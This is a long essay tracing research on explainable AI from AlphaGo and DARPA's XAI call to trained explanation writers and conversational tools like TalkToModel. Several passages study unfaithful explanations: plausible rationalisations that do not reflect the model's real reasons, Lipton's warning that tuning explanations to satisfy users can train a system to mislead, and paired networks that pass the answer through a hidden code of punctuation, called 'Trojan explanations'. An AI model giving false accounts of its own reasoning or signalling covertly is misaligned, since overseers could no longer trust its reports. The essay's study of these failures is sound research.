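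The error rate matters more for explanation than the duration does. Amazon's analysts read a large share of the replies and marked those that were incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. The error rate during the 2017 semi-finals was between 21 and 29 per cent. At 25 per cent, if errors are independent, the chance of five sound replies in a row is 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. The Lisp advisor of the 1980s needed roughly five replies to get from its recommendation to the examples that followed "Huh?". The finalists later cut their error rate to about 11 per cent, which would raise the chance of five sound replies to 56 per cent.

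The socialbots also relied a good deal on hand-built parts. Many teams used separate modules for news, facts, weather and so on, and a manager program ranked the candidate replies. Ram and colleagues found that designing the user's experience of the conversation took the least effort and brought the largest gains. None of this work involved explaining a decision. A socialbot only had to be enjoyable to talk to, and most people ended the conversation in under two minutes.

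### Whether machines lacked words or reasons

After conversations like these, it was natural to think that language was what AI systems lacked. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told Knight that language must be central to any humanlike AI system. Toyota was funding a project at MIT, under Gerald Sussman, to develop automated driving systems that could explain why they had taken a particular action, and Knight thought that talking was the obvious way for a car to do this. When Knight asked whether people would need to communicate with systems like AlphaGo, Silver said that it might matter for some applications, such as health care, where people may need to know the reason for a decision.

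Knight's sources expected that a machine would need common sense about the physical world and about other people before it could converse properly. With that common sense, Le's program would have known what a centipede looks like. But a system can understand a subject without knowing how it made its own decisions. The television commentators in Seoul spoke fluently and understood Go deeply. After the game they could have offered excellent reasons for move 37, but those would have been their own reasons, not AlphaGo's. John Leonard, who led another of Toyota's projects at MIT, seems to have seen this difficulty. He agreed that a car should ideally give an explanation as well as an answer, but he told Knight that "building systems that know what they know is a really hard problem".

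The other diagnosis came about two years later from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In Communications of the ACM's *AI, Explain Yourself*, he said that a network trained on thousands of pictures with and without cats develops a "gut instinct" for what is a cat. People who recognise a cat will mention its pointy ears and tail if asked, but Davis argued that this doesn't explain how they recognised it, and that giving such an account "is a different task". A network that has learned only to recognise cats has not learned that task, and giving it a vocabulary would not change that.

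Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, built an accurate neural network for a large insurance company but could not explain it to them. Expertise in machine learning might not have helped the company understand it, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016). Malioutov also offered a less accurate set of rules that he could describe in simple terms. The company chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it.

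*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is whatever else the model can convey about its output afterward. A model might be transparent because a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because the training method is well understood. Lipton calls the first of these simulatability, a word later researchers mostly use for predicting a model's answers. A person could not easily work through a deep network's calculation, and its training method was not well understood, but Lipton denied that simpler models were always better. A rule list can grow too long for anyone to follow, and a weighted sum may match a network's accuracy only if engineers first process its inputs so heavily that the inputs no longer mean anything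 to a reader.

Lipton thought that neural networks' internal representations gave them an advantage for some kinds of post-hoc explanation, because researchers could turn the representations into pictures or words. But he worried about how anyone would produce the words. He described a system in which one model learns to play a game and a second learns from human players' explanations to put the first model's situation into sentences. The sentences may sound right without describing why the first model moved as it did. If developers then tune such explanations to satisfy users, they may train a system to mislead, even unintentionally. Lipton compared this to college admissions, where, according to journalists and social scientists, talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguises discrimination. European lawmakers were then introducing a right to explanation, and he asked how anyone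 could show that an explanation was correct "and not merely appeasing".

There was also evidence that the claim of "no reasons" was too strong. Nautilus reports an experiment by Abhishek Das, Dhruv Batra and colleagues on a network that answers questions about pictures and looks at only a small patch at a time. The researchers asked it whether a window had drapes and tracked where it looked. It went to the bottom of the picture instead of looking for a window, and stopped if it found a bed, apparently because the training pictures with drapes were often of bedrooms. "There is a bed" is a reason short enough to give in conversation, and it probably reflects how the network reached its answer. But the network could not have given that reason, and a captioning model trained on human explanations would have been more likely to mention fabric at the window.

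Inferring a system's reasons from outside can be unreliable. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, who builds rule-based systems, told Nautilus that a complex model may have many possible explanations, and asked whether researchers would just pick the one they wanted to be correct. The drapes result is better supported because the researchers could see which part of the picture the network focused on, but this doesn't show that the bed determined its answer. The researchers could have strengthened their case by removing the bed from the picture and checking whether the answer changed.

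### What AlphaGo could have said about move 37

If DeepMind had given AlphaGo perfect English and full access to its own calculations, the program could have explained move 37 by saying that, of the moves it had examined, this one led to the positions with the best estimated chance of winning. If someone had asked why it hadn't played a more usual move, it could have given the lower estimate for that move and shown the replies it had predicted. These answers would have been faithful, and they would have taken seconds instead of days, so the lack of language, or at least of a better display, did slow the team down.

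A Go player would then ask what was so good about those positions. AlphaGo could not have answered, because its estimate of them came from a value network, which computed it by arithmetic on unlabelled activations. Nothing in the network had to correspond to a concept such as "influence in the centre". Asking "why?" again would not have helped as it did with MYCIN, because AlphaGo's only goal was to win, and its first answer had already given that goal.

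DeepMind's two findings do little to explain why AlphaGo chose the move. The figure of one in 10,000 explains why the audience was surprised by the move, but is not a reason to play it. Google's account just after the match gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat. Knight concludes that in a way the machine knew Lee would be blindsided. I think that goes too far if "knew" means that the surprise played a part in the choice, because DeepMind describes a program that picked the move most likely to win and gave no separate credit for surprise. The other finding, that the practice games showed a strong positional advantage, mostly restates that AlphaGo rated the move highly.

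Ten years later, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was still explaining move 37 by its result. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win, and he calls this a display of incredible foresight. It may have been, but a stone can turn out to be useful for reasons unrelated to why it was placed, so the later course of the game cannot show what the program's estimate depended on in March 2016. To find out, one would have to change the part of the board where the stone later mattered and see whether AlphaGo still preferred move 37.

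AlphaGo could not explain move 37, more because it lacked reportable reasons than because it lacked language. This problem is not unique to machines, since expert Go players also find it hard to say precisely why they made a move. The order in which the two problems are fixed matters. A system that can report its reasons can at least print a table for its engineers, even without language, whereas one that gained language first would be like the film chatbot, able to answer any question but not from access to its reasons.

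### DARPA's call for explainable AI

On 10 August 2016, the day after Knight's article, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals for a four-year research programme. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), its call for proposals, attributes the problem partly to AI's success. The early systems that could explain themselves using a record of their steps were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. The learned models that replaced them worked better but built their own internal representations of the world.

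At a briefing for applicants the next day, the programme's manager, David Gunning, showed AlphaGo and Watson as examples of the new systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) lists beside them the questions a user would want to ask, beginning with "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" MYCIN had been able to answer both kinds of question about its own rules. Gunning expected to fund eight to twelve teams to build explainable systems, at $800,000 to $2 million a year each.

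The call suggested three ways to go about it:

- "Deep explanation" would change how networks learn, so that their internal features correspond to ideas people recognise, or would train a second network to write the explanations, as researchers had just begun to do.
- "Interpretable models" would replace the network with something more readable, such as a short list of rules that a program learns from data.
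- "Model induction" would treat the system as a sealed box, try many inputs, and fit a simpler model to the results. For a refused loan applicant, it might submit a thousand slightly altered applications and find a weighted sum of income, debts and so on that gives nearly the same decisions in her neighbourhood.

The call describes an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, which Gunning charted with deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method. The chart's explainability scale was labelled "notional", so it illustrated a belief rather than a measurement. Under model induction, the call more worryingly suggests that developers might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. A simpler model fitted to a system's behaviour can be checked against new inputs, but a plausible story need not predict anything, and Lipton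 had warned about exactly such stories that summer.

DARPA's planned measures could catch some of these rationalisations. Users would rate how clear and useful an explanation was, and a good rationalisation would score well. But evaluators would also ask users to predict what the system would do next, and would check whether the explanations improved their decisions and led them to trust the system when they should. Explanations that gave false reasons would often fail these tests, but some would pass because people can predict a system well from their own knowledge of the task.

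DARPA's call asked for an interface that "should include an explanation dialog" so that users could explore an explanation in more detail. When asked whether one-shot explanations were acceptable, DARPA replied in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), dated 26 August, "Sure, if you can provide the perfect explanation in one turn." DARPA expected an effective explanation to need some interaction, but said this was "not mandatory".

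Other answers in the document narrowed the task further. An explanation did not have to persuade the user that it was correct, only to give an understandable rationale for the machine's decision. This was sensible, since a requirement to persuade would have favoured plausible explanations over faithful ones. Developers also did not have to tailor explanations to the user's expertise. The test users would all have average knowledge of the subject, and the evaluations would not compare novices with experts. Moore and Paris had listed follow-up questions and sensitivity to the listener among their requirements for expert systems in 1991, but DARPA's programme required neither.

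## Neural networks trained to write explanations, 2016 to 2021

By the time DARPA published its call in August 2016, two groups had built neural networks that gave reasons for their outputs. In March, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics described a network that wrote a sentence to justify its identification of a bird, though nothing in its training required the sentence to give the actual reason for the identification. In June, a group at MIT described a network that picked a few words out of a text and made its prediction from those words alone. It could only quote these words as its explanation.

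### Sentences that justify the name of a bird

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) started with an image classifier that could tell 200 North American bird species apart with 84 per cent accuracy. They added a recurrent network, which wrote word by word like the film chatbot, and gave it the classifier's image features and predicted species. They trained it to finish sentences such as "This is a western grebe because...". A good ending had to be true of the photograph and distinguish the species from others. For example, a large bird with a white neck and a black back could be a western grebe or a Laysan albatross, but a red eye rules out the albatross.

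The training objective had one part for each of these requirements. For the first, the researchers used 11,788 photographs, each with five sentences that people had written to describe the bird. Training made each word of these sentences more probable, given the words before it, the photograph and the species. For the second, the network wrote a sentence of its own, and a separate program guessed the species from that sentence without the photograph. The network's reward was the probability that this program gave to the correct species. Together, training aimed to increase

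log P(human sentence | image, species) + λ × E[P(species | generated sentence)]

where E is the average over the sentences the network might write, and λ sets how much the second part counts.

Suppose the photograph shows a bronzed cowbird. If the network writes "this is a black bird", the guessing program might give the cowbird a probability of 0.05. If the sentence also mentions the red eye, the probability might rise to 0.6. Training uses this probability as a reward, so it pushes the network toward the sentence with the red eye twelve times as strongly as toward the vaguer one. The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Ordinary training doesn't work here because it relies on gradual changes, and a sentence either contains a word or it doesn't.

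The guessing program identified the right species from 59 per cent of the full network's sentences, compared with 22 per cent for a version that only described pictures. Hendricks and colleagues considered this comparison unfair because they had trained the full network to satisfy that program. They also asked two experienced bird-watchers to rank sentences from five versions of the network for 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, and the description-only version averaged 3.11. Random ranking would give every version an average of 3, so the bird-watchers' preference was slight.

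The researchers distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how the classifier works, from "justification" explanations, which show that the visible evidence fits the answer, and they chose to produce justifications. Neither part of the training objective referred to the classifier's reasons. If the classifier had recognised a grebe by the water around it, a sentence about the red eye would still have earned the same reward. The writing network received the classifier's image features, so its sentences could have included some information about the decision, but training did not reward it for including that information.

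One of the paper's demonstrations suggests that the connection was loose. When the researchers gave the network a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", it wrote that the bird had a red belly and a blue head. Painted buntings have those colours, but the bird in the photograph did not. The network was partly describing what birds of that name usually look like, so if a classifier had mistaken a swallow for a bunting, the network could have written a sentence supporting the mistake.

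*Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) added a critic that breaks each candidate sentence into phrases, searches the image for each one, and ranks sentences higher when it finds their phrases. The critic could catch errors like the swallow's red belly, but it could not establish whether the classifier had used a feature that was in the picture.

### Predictions from a few selected words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, divided the work between two networks. The generator reads a text and marks each word to keep or drop. The encoder receives only the kept words and makes the prediction. Nobody tells the generator which words to keep. The two networks train together to minimise

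(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between keeping and dropping)

The first term is small when the kept words are enough for a good prediction. The second favours short selections, and the third favours unbroken phrases. In the beer-review experiments, λ₁ was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂ was twice as large. With λ₁ at 0.0003, keeping seven consecutive words in the middle of a review adds a penalty of 7 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0033, while keeping seven scattered words adds 7 × 0.0003 + 14 × 0.0006 = 0.0105. A network that read whole reviews had an average squared error of 0.0087, on ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so scattered words would have to remove most of that error to justify the larger penalty.

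The reviews came from a website whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. People who like one quality of a beer tend to like the others, so a remark about smell can help predict the rating for appearance. To reduce this correlation, the researchers trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each quality, choosing reviews whose rating for that quality was hardest to predict from their other ratings. They tested the selections on 994 reviews in which people had marked the sentences that discussed each quality. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from the sentences marked for the relevant quality. All methods selected 13 or 14 per cent of the text for appearance and 7 per cent for smell and palate.

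| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model of words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Network with attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

Attention is a set of weights, adding up to 1, that a network uses to combine parts of its input. Researchers often read a high weight as a sign of importance, but the network still receives the words with low weights. The encoder receives only the words that the generator selects. If the generator keeps "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", the encoder calculates the rating from those words alone, so the design guarantees part of a faithful explanation. But changing a dropped word can still change the rating, because the generator reads the whole review and may select different words in response.

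Lei said in the World Economic Forum's *Asking computers to explain their decisions* that doctors distrust machine learning largely because "there's no evidence". The group had also applied the method to thousands of pathology reports on breast biopsies. A doctor can look up a quoted phrase in the report and judge whether it supports the diagnosis, but the quotation does not show why the generator chose that phrase or how the encoder got from it to an answer.

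The generator's freedom to choose which text to keep turned out to be a serious weakness. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) points out that training could produce a code shared by the two networks. The generator could predict the answer from the whole text, then keep only a full stop if the review is positive and only a comma if it is negative. The encoder would learn to read the code and predict accurately. The selection would be as short as possible, and the encoder would have used it to make its prediction, but a reader would learn nothing about the beer from it.

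The same paper includes a review of a beer that was "really cloudy" with "lots of sediment" and looked like swamp water. The original method kept "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and the word "no" twice. When the researchers had the generator predict the answer before choosing its words, it kept only a full stop followed by "looks", and "no" twice. They then added a third network that tries to predict the answer from the dropped words, and penalised the generator when that network succeeded. Keeping little more than punctuation no longer works well, because the third network can use the complaints about swamp water that were dropped. With this addition, the generator kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

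In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call selections that carry a hidden code "Trojan explanations" and concede that the formal definition of faithfulness does not rule them out. The highlighted comma causes the prediction, as a faithful explanation requires, but a reader who takes highlighted words as evidence about the beer will misunderstand the comma's role.

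### Half a million explanations of sentence pairs

Selected words also can't show how one thing follows from another. If a network highlights "woman" and "person", a reader can't tell whether it has learned that every woman is a person or that every person is a woman. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) made this argument for full-sentence explanations in *e-SNLI*, and paid people to write enough of them to train a network.

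The researchers used an existing collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult dressed in black holding a stick, and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The correct label is "contradiction", and the explanation reads "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." In all, 6,325 people wrote explanations. The researchers checked 1,000 of the explanations and estimated that just under 10 per cent were wrong.

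They then compared two ways to use the explanations. A predict-then-explain network chose a label and wrote an explanation for it. Its labels were 83.96 per cent accurate, compared with 84.01 per cent for a network that gave no explanations. The researchers read its explanations for the first 100 test pairs. Among the 80 pairs it labelled correctly, they judged about 35 per cent of the explanations correct. An explain-then-predict system wrote the explanation first, and a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to 81.71 per cent, but they judged about 64 per cent of the best version's explanations correct.

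People had to read the explanations to produce these scores. The usual automatic measure, BLEU, counts the words and phrases that a text shares with reference texts. The predict-then-explain network scored 22.40 on it, and a third person's explanation, compared with those of two others, scored 22.51. By this measure the network's explanations were about as good as a person's, although most of them were wrong. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that later researchers who used the dataset still had to compare samples of 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

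Camburu and colleagues thought that having the network explain first gave more reason to trust that it had reached a correct label for the right reasons. This design makes the label depend on the explanation, much as the beer ratings depend on the kept words, but it leaves room for a similar code. People tended to write "X implies Y" when the first sentence implied the second, and "just because X doesn't mean Y" when it neither implied nor contradicted it. A network given only the human explanations could recover the label 96.83 per cent of the time. The network that writes the explanation could therefore choose a label from the sentence pair and signal it with a stock phrase, whatever words filled the X and Y.

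Other results suggest that choosing labels and explaining them were largely separate skills. On MultiNLI, a collection of more varied writing, the predict-then-explain network still chose the right label about 57 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. In a sample of 100 pairs, under 2 per cent of its explanations for the correctly labelled pairs were correct, and most were nonsense or off topic. The network therefore chose those labels by some means other than the reasoning in its explanations.

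### Explanations for a self-driving car

A Berkeley group tried to tie learned explanations more closely to a decision. For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues collected 6,984 videos, about 77 hours, filmed from the dashboards of cars with human drivers. People watched the videos, imagined they were driving instructors, and described over 26,000 actions and the reasons for them. One wrote that the car was moving into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping".

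The system had a controller, which predicted acceleration and changes of course from the video, and a second network that wrote the descriptions and reasons. The controller divided each image into a grid and used attention to weight its regions. The researchers tried three arrangements:

- With strong alignment, the writing network used the controller's attention weights directly.
- With weak alignment, it had its own weights, but training penalised it when they differed from the controller's.
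- With no alignment, it chose its own weights without any penalty. The researchers called the results rationalisations.

The penalty for weak alignment is the sum of α × log(α/β) over the regions, where α is the controller's weight for a region and β is the writer's. If the controller weighted an image's only two regions 0.6 and 0.4 while the writer weighted them 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty would be about 0.75. It would be zero if the weights matched.

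In one clip, the controller's attention was on a slow car ahead, and the aligned versions wrote that the car in front was moving slowly. The version with no alignment missed that car and wrote "because it's turning to the right". Overall, though, the difference was small. Three people judged the explanations for 250 clips, and a majority rated 66 per cent of the weakly aligned ones correct, compared with 64 per cent with no alignment and 62.4 per cent with strong alignment, the version most closely connected to the controller.

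The judges rated only plausibility, so their ratings don't show that strong alignment made the explanations less faithful. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where a stop sign could be, which might confuse a network that has to describe what is there. They also acknowledge that a region with a high weight doesn't necessarily affect the controller's output. Even when it does, the weight doesn't show whether the light or the pedestrian in that region made the difference.

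The training explanations also had problems. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) notes that many of the clips were uneventful and that some drivers broke the rules, for instance by not stopping at a stop sign. An instructor who has to explain such an action can only give a poor reason or invent a better one.

### What training on human explanations rewards

The bird, sentence-pair and driving systems all had a weakness that Jacovi and Goldberg later described. They learned to imitate text written by people, regardless of what caused their own answers. The people who wrote that text explained why an answer was right, or why a driver had probably acted as he did, without knowing how the network would reach its answer.

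In the sentence-pair collection, for example, the word "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions. Suppose a network learns to answer "contradiction" whenever it finds that word. For a pair about a man eating and a man sleeping, the human explanation is that nobody can eat and sleep at the same time. Training rewards the network for writing this and would penalise "because the second sentence contains the word sleeping", even though that explanation would be faithful. Such shortcuts were available. When Camburu and colleagues gave a network only the second sentence of each pair, it chose the right label for 66 of 100 test pairs, but its explanations scored under 7 per cent.

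Collecting more explanations would not have solved this. Kim and colleagues said that it was impossible to obtain human explanations of what the controller "was thinking", and that the ones they had were observers' rationalisations. DARPA had accepted the same gap when it proposed a second network to write explanations. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, recall that this network would do so "without explicitly identifying the original network's semantic features". A faithful explanation would need to describe those features.

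### Contradictory explanations from one model

If a network's explanations expressed stable knowledge behind its answers, they should at least agree with one another. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for inconsistent explanations from the best explain-then-predict system in the earlier work.

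Their method started from an explanation the system had given, such as "Snowboarding is done outside." A program listed statements that contradicted it, either by removing a "not" or by putting its content into a stock phrase used for a different label. Another network, trained to work backwards, took the first sentence of the original pair and one of these statements, and wrote a new second sentence that might lead the system to give that statement as its explanation. The researchers then gave the new pair to the original system and checked whether its explanation was on the list.

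In one case, the first sentence described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence placed him outside in the snow, the system answered that it followed from the first, because "Snowboarding is done outside." When the second sentence was "The guy is outside", the system answered that it contradicted the first, because "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search found 1,044 contradictions from 9,824 test pairs, of which 540 were distinct. The researchers read 100 of these and judged that 82 per cent came from realistic sentences, which implies about 443 realistic contradictions, or 4.5 for every 100 test pairs. The search counted a contradiction only if the system produced the exact words of a statement on the list, so it must have missed others. However, the search was designed to provoke contradictions, and the researchers found none when they read through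 dozens of ordinary test explanations.

A contradiction between two explanations shows that something is wrong, but not what. Camburu and colleagues note that both explanations could be faithful if the system reasoned badly in one of the two cases. For example, a network that answers questions about pictures might detect a dog when asked one question, miss it when asked another, and report both results accurately. In the snowboarding case, the false statement did cause the label, because the network that chose the label received no other input. But a settled belief about where people snowboard can't have produced both statements, and neither statement shows how the system came to generate it.

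### Explanations that give away the answer

Instead of comparing a model's explanations with human ones, researchers can measure simulatability, which is whether the explanations help an observer predict the model's answers. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that a written explanation can pass this test by giving away the answer. One of their questions asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the choices "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". A model chose "exhaustion" and explained, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." An observer who reads this can predict the answer, but learns almost nothing about why the model preferred it to "passing out".

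Human explanations often reveal the answer too. The researchers estimated that an observer who saw only the explanation could name the answer for about 85 per cent of human explanations in a set of common-sense questions, and about 97 per cent in e-SNLI. They did not consider this a fault in itself, since a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious. But it means an observer may succeed by reading the answer off the explanation.

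Their score starts from a single example. It gives 1 point if the explanation turns an observer's wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. The researchers average the points separately for explanations that give away the answer and explanations that don't, and then take the midpoint:

LAS = ½ × (average for non-leaking explanations + average for leaking explanations)

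Suppose 90 of 100 explanations reveal the answer and raise the observer's accuracy on those cases from 80 to 100 per cent, while the other ten lower it from 70 to 50 per cent. Overall accuracy rises from 79 to 95 per cent. But the adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so the loss in the smaller group cancels the gain in the larger one, and the score is ½ × (−20 + 20) = 0.

The researchers rebuilt several designs with T5, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and used another copy of T5 as the observer. On the common-sense questions, the observer correctly predicted 92.3 per cent of a predict-then-explain model's answers when given the model's explanations, and 90.1 per cent of people's answers when given theirs. After adjustment, however, people scored higher, at 14.7 against −1.3 for the model. The best model, which wrote one explanation in favour of each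 possible answer and then chose among them, scored 10.3. A model that wrote its explanations without access to its own answer scored −7.1 on these questions and −15.8 on the sentence pairs, so its explanations often pointed the observer to an answer it had not given.

BLEU scores did not correlate with the adjusted scores, and human ratings were little better as a guide. When the researchers asked online workers to rate explanations out of five, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. A developer who relied on such ratings would tend to choose a system that restated its answers.

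The adjustment is incomplete, because an explanation that repeats the answer still earns a point if the observer couldn't have guessed the answer from the question. T5 was also an imperfect substitute for a human observer. When three of the researchers took the observer's place for 600 examples, their judgements of which explanations leaked the answer had a correlation of 0.53 with T5's, but the correlation for the scores of individual examples was 0.29.

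Hase and colleagues also trained a model and an observer together. They rewarded the model when its explanation helped the observer predict its answer from the question, and penalised it when the observer could predict the answer from the explanation alone. For one model, this reduced the share of explanations that gave away the answer from 85.6 to 75.2 per cent. Only one of the four models trained with the more stable of two methods had a statistically significant improvement in its adjusted score.

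### Larger language models in place of separate explanation writers

None of these systems could answer a follow-up question. The bird network produced one sentence for each photograph and could not take a question such as "why does the eye matter?", and the driving network kept no record of the explanation it had just given a passenger. Each new task also required a new set of human explanations, and the results on MultiNLI showed that a network could fail badly at writing explanations outside the data it was trained on.

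Larger language models made much of this machinery unnecessary. T5 used one network to produce both answers and explanations as text, although researchers still trained it on examples for each task. Its successors could explain an answer on request without a special collection of explanations, because they had learned from general text in which people give reasons for things. That text contained no more information about a model's computation than the sentences in e-SNLI did. From 2022, researchers also began asking models to write out their reasoning before answering, much as in the explain-then-predict design.

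Researchers still study explanations that select words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, studies highlighted words, free-text explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and uses highlights to guide a model towards more faithful free-text explanations. The human explanations have outlasted the networks first trained on them. According to *X-Blocks* (2026), the Berkeley driving videos have become a benchmark for newer models that process both images and language, so the reasons that observers supplied in 2018 are still the standard for a car's explanations.

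## Explanation as a dialogue with the user, 2017 to 2026

While some researchers trained networks to write explanations, others asked what users needed from an explanation. They proposed a conversation in which the user could ask for more detail or a different comparison. In most of the systems they built, one model makes the decision and a separate program answers questions about it.

### What people want when they ask why

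The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explaining is something one person does for another. On his account, the explainer first finds out what caused an event and then answers someone's question about it, and the answer has to follow the ordinary rules of conversation. Hilton took those rules from the philosopher Paul Grice, who thought that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to say only what she has evidence for (quality), give as much information as they need and no more (quantity), keep to the point (relation) and be clear (manner).

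A bank that sends a refused applicant every weight and activation in its network obeys the rule of quality but breaks the rules of quantity and manner. If the bank instead tells her that her income was the reason, when it was actually that she applied at 1:10 a.m., it breaks the rule of quality but obeys the other two. In a conversation, she can notice and say when an answer is too long, off the point or unclear, but she can't notice when a short, clear and relevant answer is false.

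Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought this work to AI researchers in a review that he released in 2017 and published in 2019. One of its main findings was that people's questions are contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without naming the other. A loan applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" might mean "rather than accepted", "rather than offered a smaller loan" or "when my brother, who earns the same, was accepted". Her income might answer the first question but not the third. Miller also found that people explain an event by giving one or two of its many causes, and tend to choose those that are unusual or that separate what happened from what didn't. A program that doesn't know which comparison the applicant has in mind can't choose causes well, and letting her ask again is one way to find out. Moore and Paris had reached much the same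 view in their 1991 requirements for expert systems.

Dan Weld, another computer scientist, wanted people to be able to question a machine as a teacher questions a student. "Different audiences want different levels of detail," he said in an interview with Davey (2017), in *Explainable AI*. Weld and Gagan Bansal later gave a further reason for follow-up questions. The user can't know whether what an explanation leaves out matters, so they suggested letting her keep asking until she is satisfied.

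In one imagined dialogue, a user questions a network that tells pictures of dogs from pictures of fish. It correctly labels her picture "fish", and an explanation highlights the parts of the picture that counted most. She worries that the network is relying on the background, so she asks which training pictures influenced the answer, and gets pictures of clownfish among sea anemones. She then removes the background from her own picture and resubmits it. Each reply comes from a new test of the network. If a language model made up the replies instead, she could learn only that its story was consistent, however many questions she asked.

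### How TalkToModel answers a question

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system that uses a language model to interpret users' questions but not to write the explanations. Suppose a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) were ten points higher. The language model translates her question into a query in a small programming language, which selects the patients over 30, raises their BMI by ten and requests predictions. Ordinary software runs the query on the diabetes model, and the system inserts the results into sentences that its designers wrote in advance. In the published example, the model predicts diabetes for 53.2 per cent of these patients as they are and for 69.9 per cent with the higher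 BMI.

The user can then ask which features matter most "for these people". The query language has an operation that looks up the last group she selected, so the system answers for patients over 30. The two most important features are glucose and a measure of family history. MYCIN could not use earlier questions in this way.

The language model can still turn a question into the wrong query. Slack and colleagues trained it on 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries, which a program generated by inserting a dataset's feature names into hand-written examples. They also restricted its output to valid queries. The best version produced exactly the right query for 76.8 per cent of test questions about diabetes and 63.5 per cent of those about credit. When the query is wrong, the user gets a correct answer to a question she didn't ask. She may notice, because the reply repeats the group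 and the change it refers to.

Questions about what a model would predict are the easy part, since the software only has to run the model. "Why?" is harder. TalkToModel answers it by ranking the features by importance, and different methods can give different rankings. One is LIME, a version of the "model induction" that DARPA had suggested. Another is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features according to how much each contributes on average when added to the others. TalkToModel runs SHAP and four versions of LIME, then tests each ranking by adding small random changes to the features it puts at the top. If those features really matter, the prediction should move. For a set of features *S*, the test measures

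Fudge(*S*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* + noise on the features in *S*)|

where *f*(*x*) is the model's predicted probability for the case in question. The ranking's score is Fudge(top 1) + Fudge(top 2) + … + Fudge(top *K*), where *K* is half the number of features.

Suppose a loan model has four features, so *K* is 2. One method ranks income first and debts second. Adding noise to income alone changes the probability of approval by 0.10 on average, and adding noise to both changes it by 0.12, for a total score of 0.22. Another method ranks address first and debts second. Adding noise to address alone changes the probability by 0.01 on average, and adding noise to both changes it by 0.05, for a total score of 0.06. TalkToModel would use the first ranking because it has the higher score.

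The faithfulness of the conversation therefore depends on these tools. The test picks the best of five rankings, but even that one may be poor. Because the noise is small, the test also provides little evidence about how a large rise in income would change the prediction. A ranking, like a counterfactual, doesn't show how the network computes the prediction. Still, the system checks its explanation against the model before giving it. A chatbot that explains its own answers has no such tools unless someone adds them, so the faithfulness of its explanations has to be assessed separately.

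*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a stricter separation between the language model and the results. In its Explainability Assistant, the language model chooses which tools to run and writes a sentence announcing what it is about to do, but the software displays the results directly to the user without passing them to the language model. The designers wanted to keep patients' data away from the company that runs the language model. The language model therefore can't misreport a result, but it also can't rephrase one for someone who doesn't understand it. Five people with healthcare backgrounds used both the assistant and a conventional dashboard of charts and menus to examine the same heart disease model. Neither was clearly better, and the three who gave interviews all wanted a combination of the two.

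### Finding an answer and understanding a model

Slack and colleagues also compared TalkToModel with a dashboard in a study of 45 healthcare workers, almost none of whom had studied machine learning, and 13 machine learning professionals. Each person used each interface to answer five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, with "could not determine" as an option. The healthcare workers answered 86.2 per cent of the questions with TalkToModel and got 91.8 per cent of those right. With the dashboard they answered 74.7 per cent and got 66.1 per cent of those right. They therefore answered about 79 per cent of all the questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49 per cent with the dashboard. The professionals made no mistakes on the questions they answered with TalkToModel, but got 37.5 per cent wrong with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and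 159 seconds with the dashboard.

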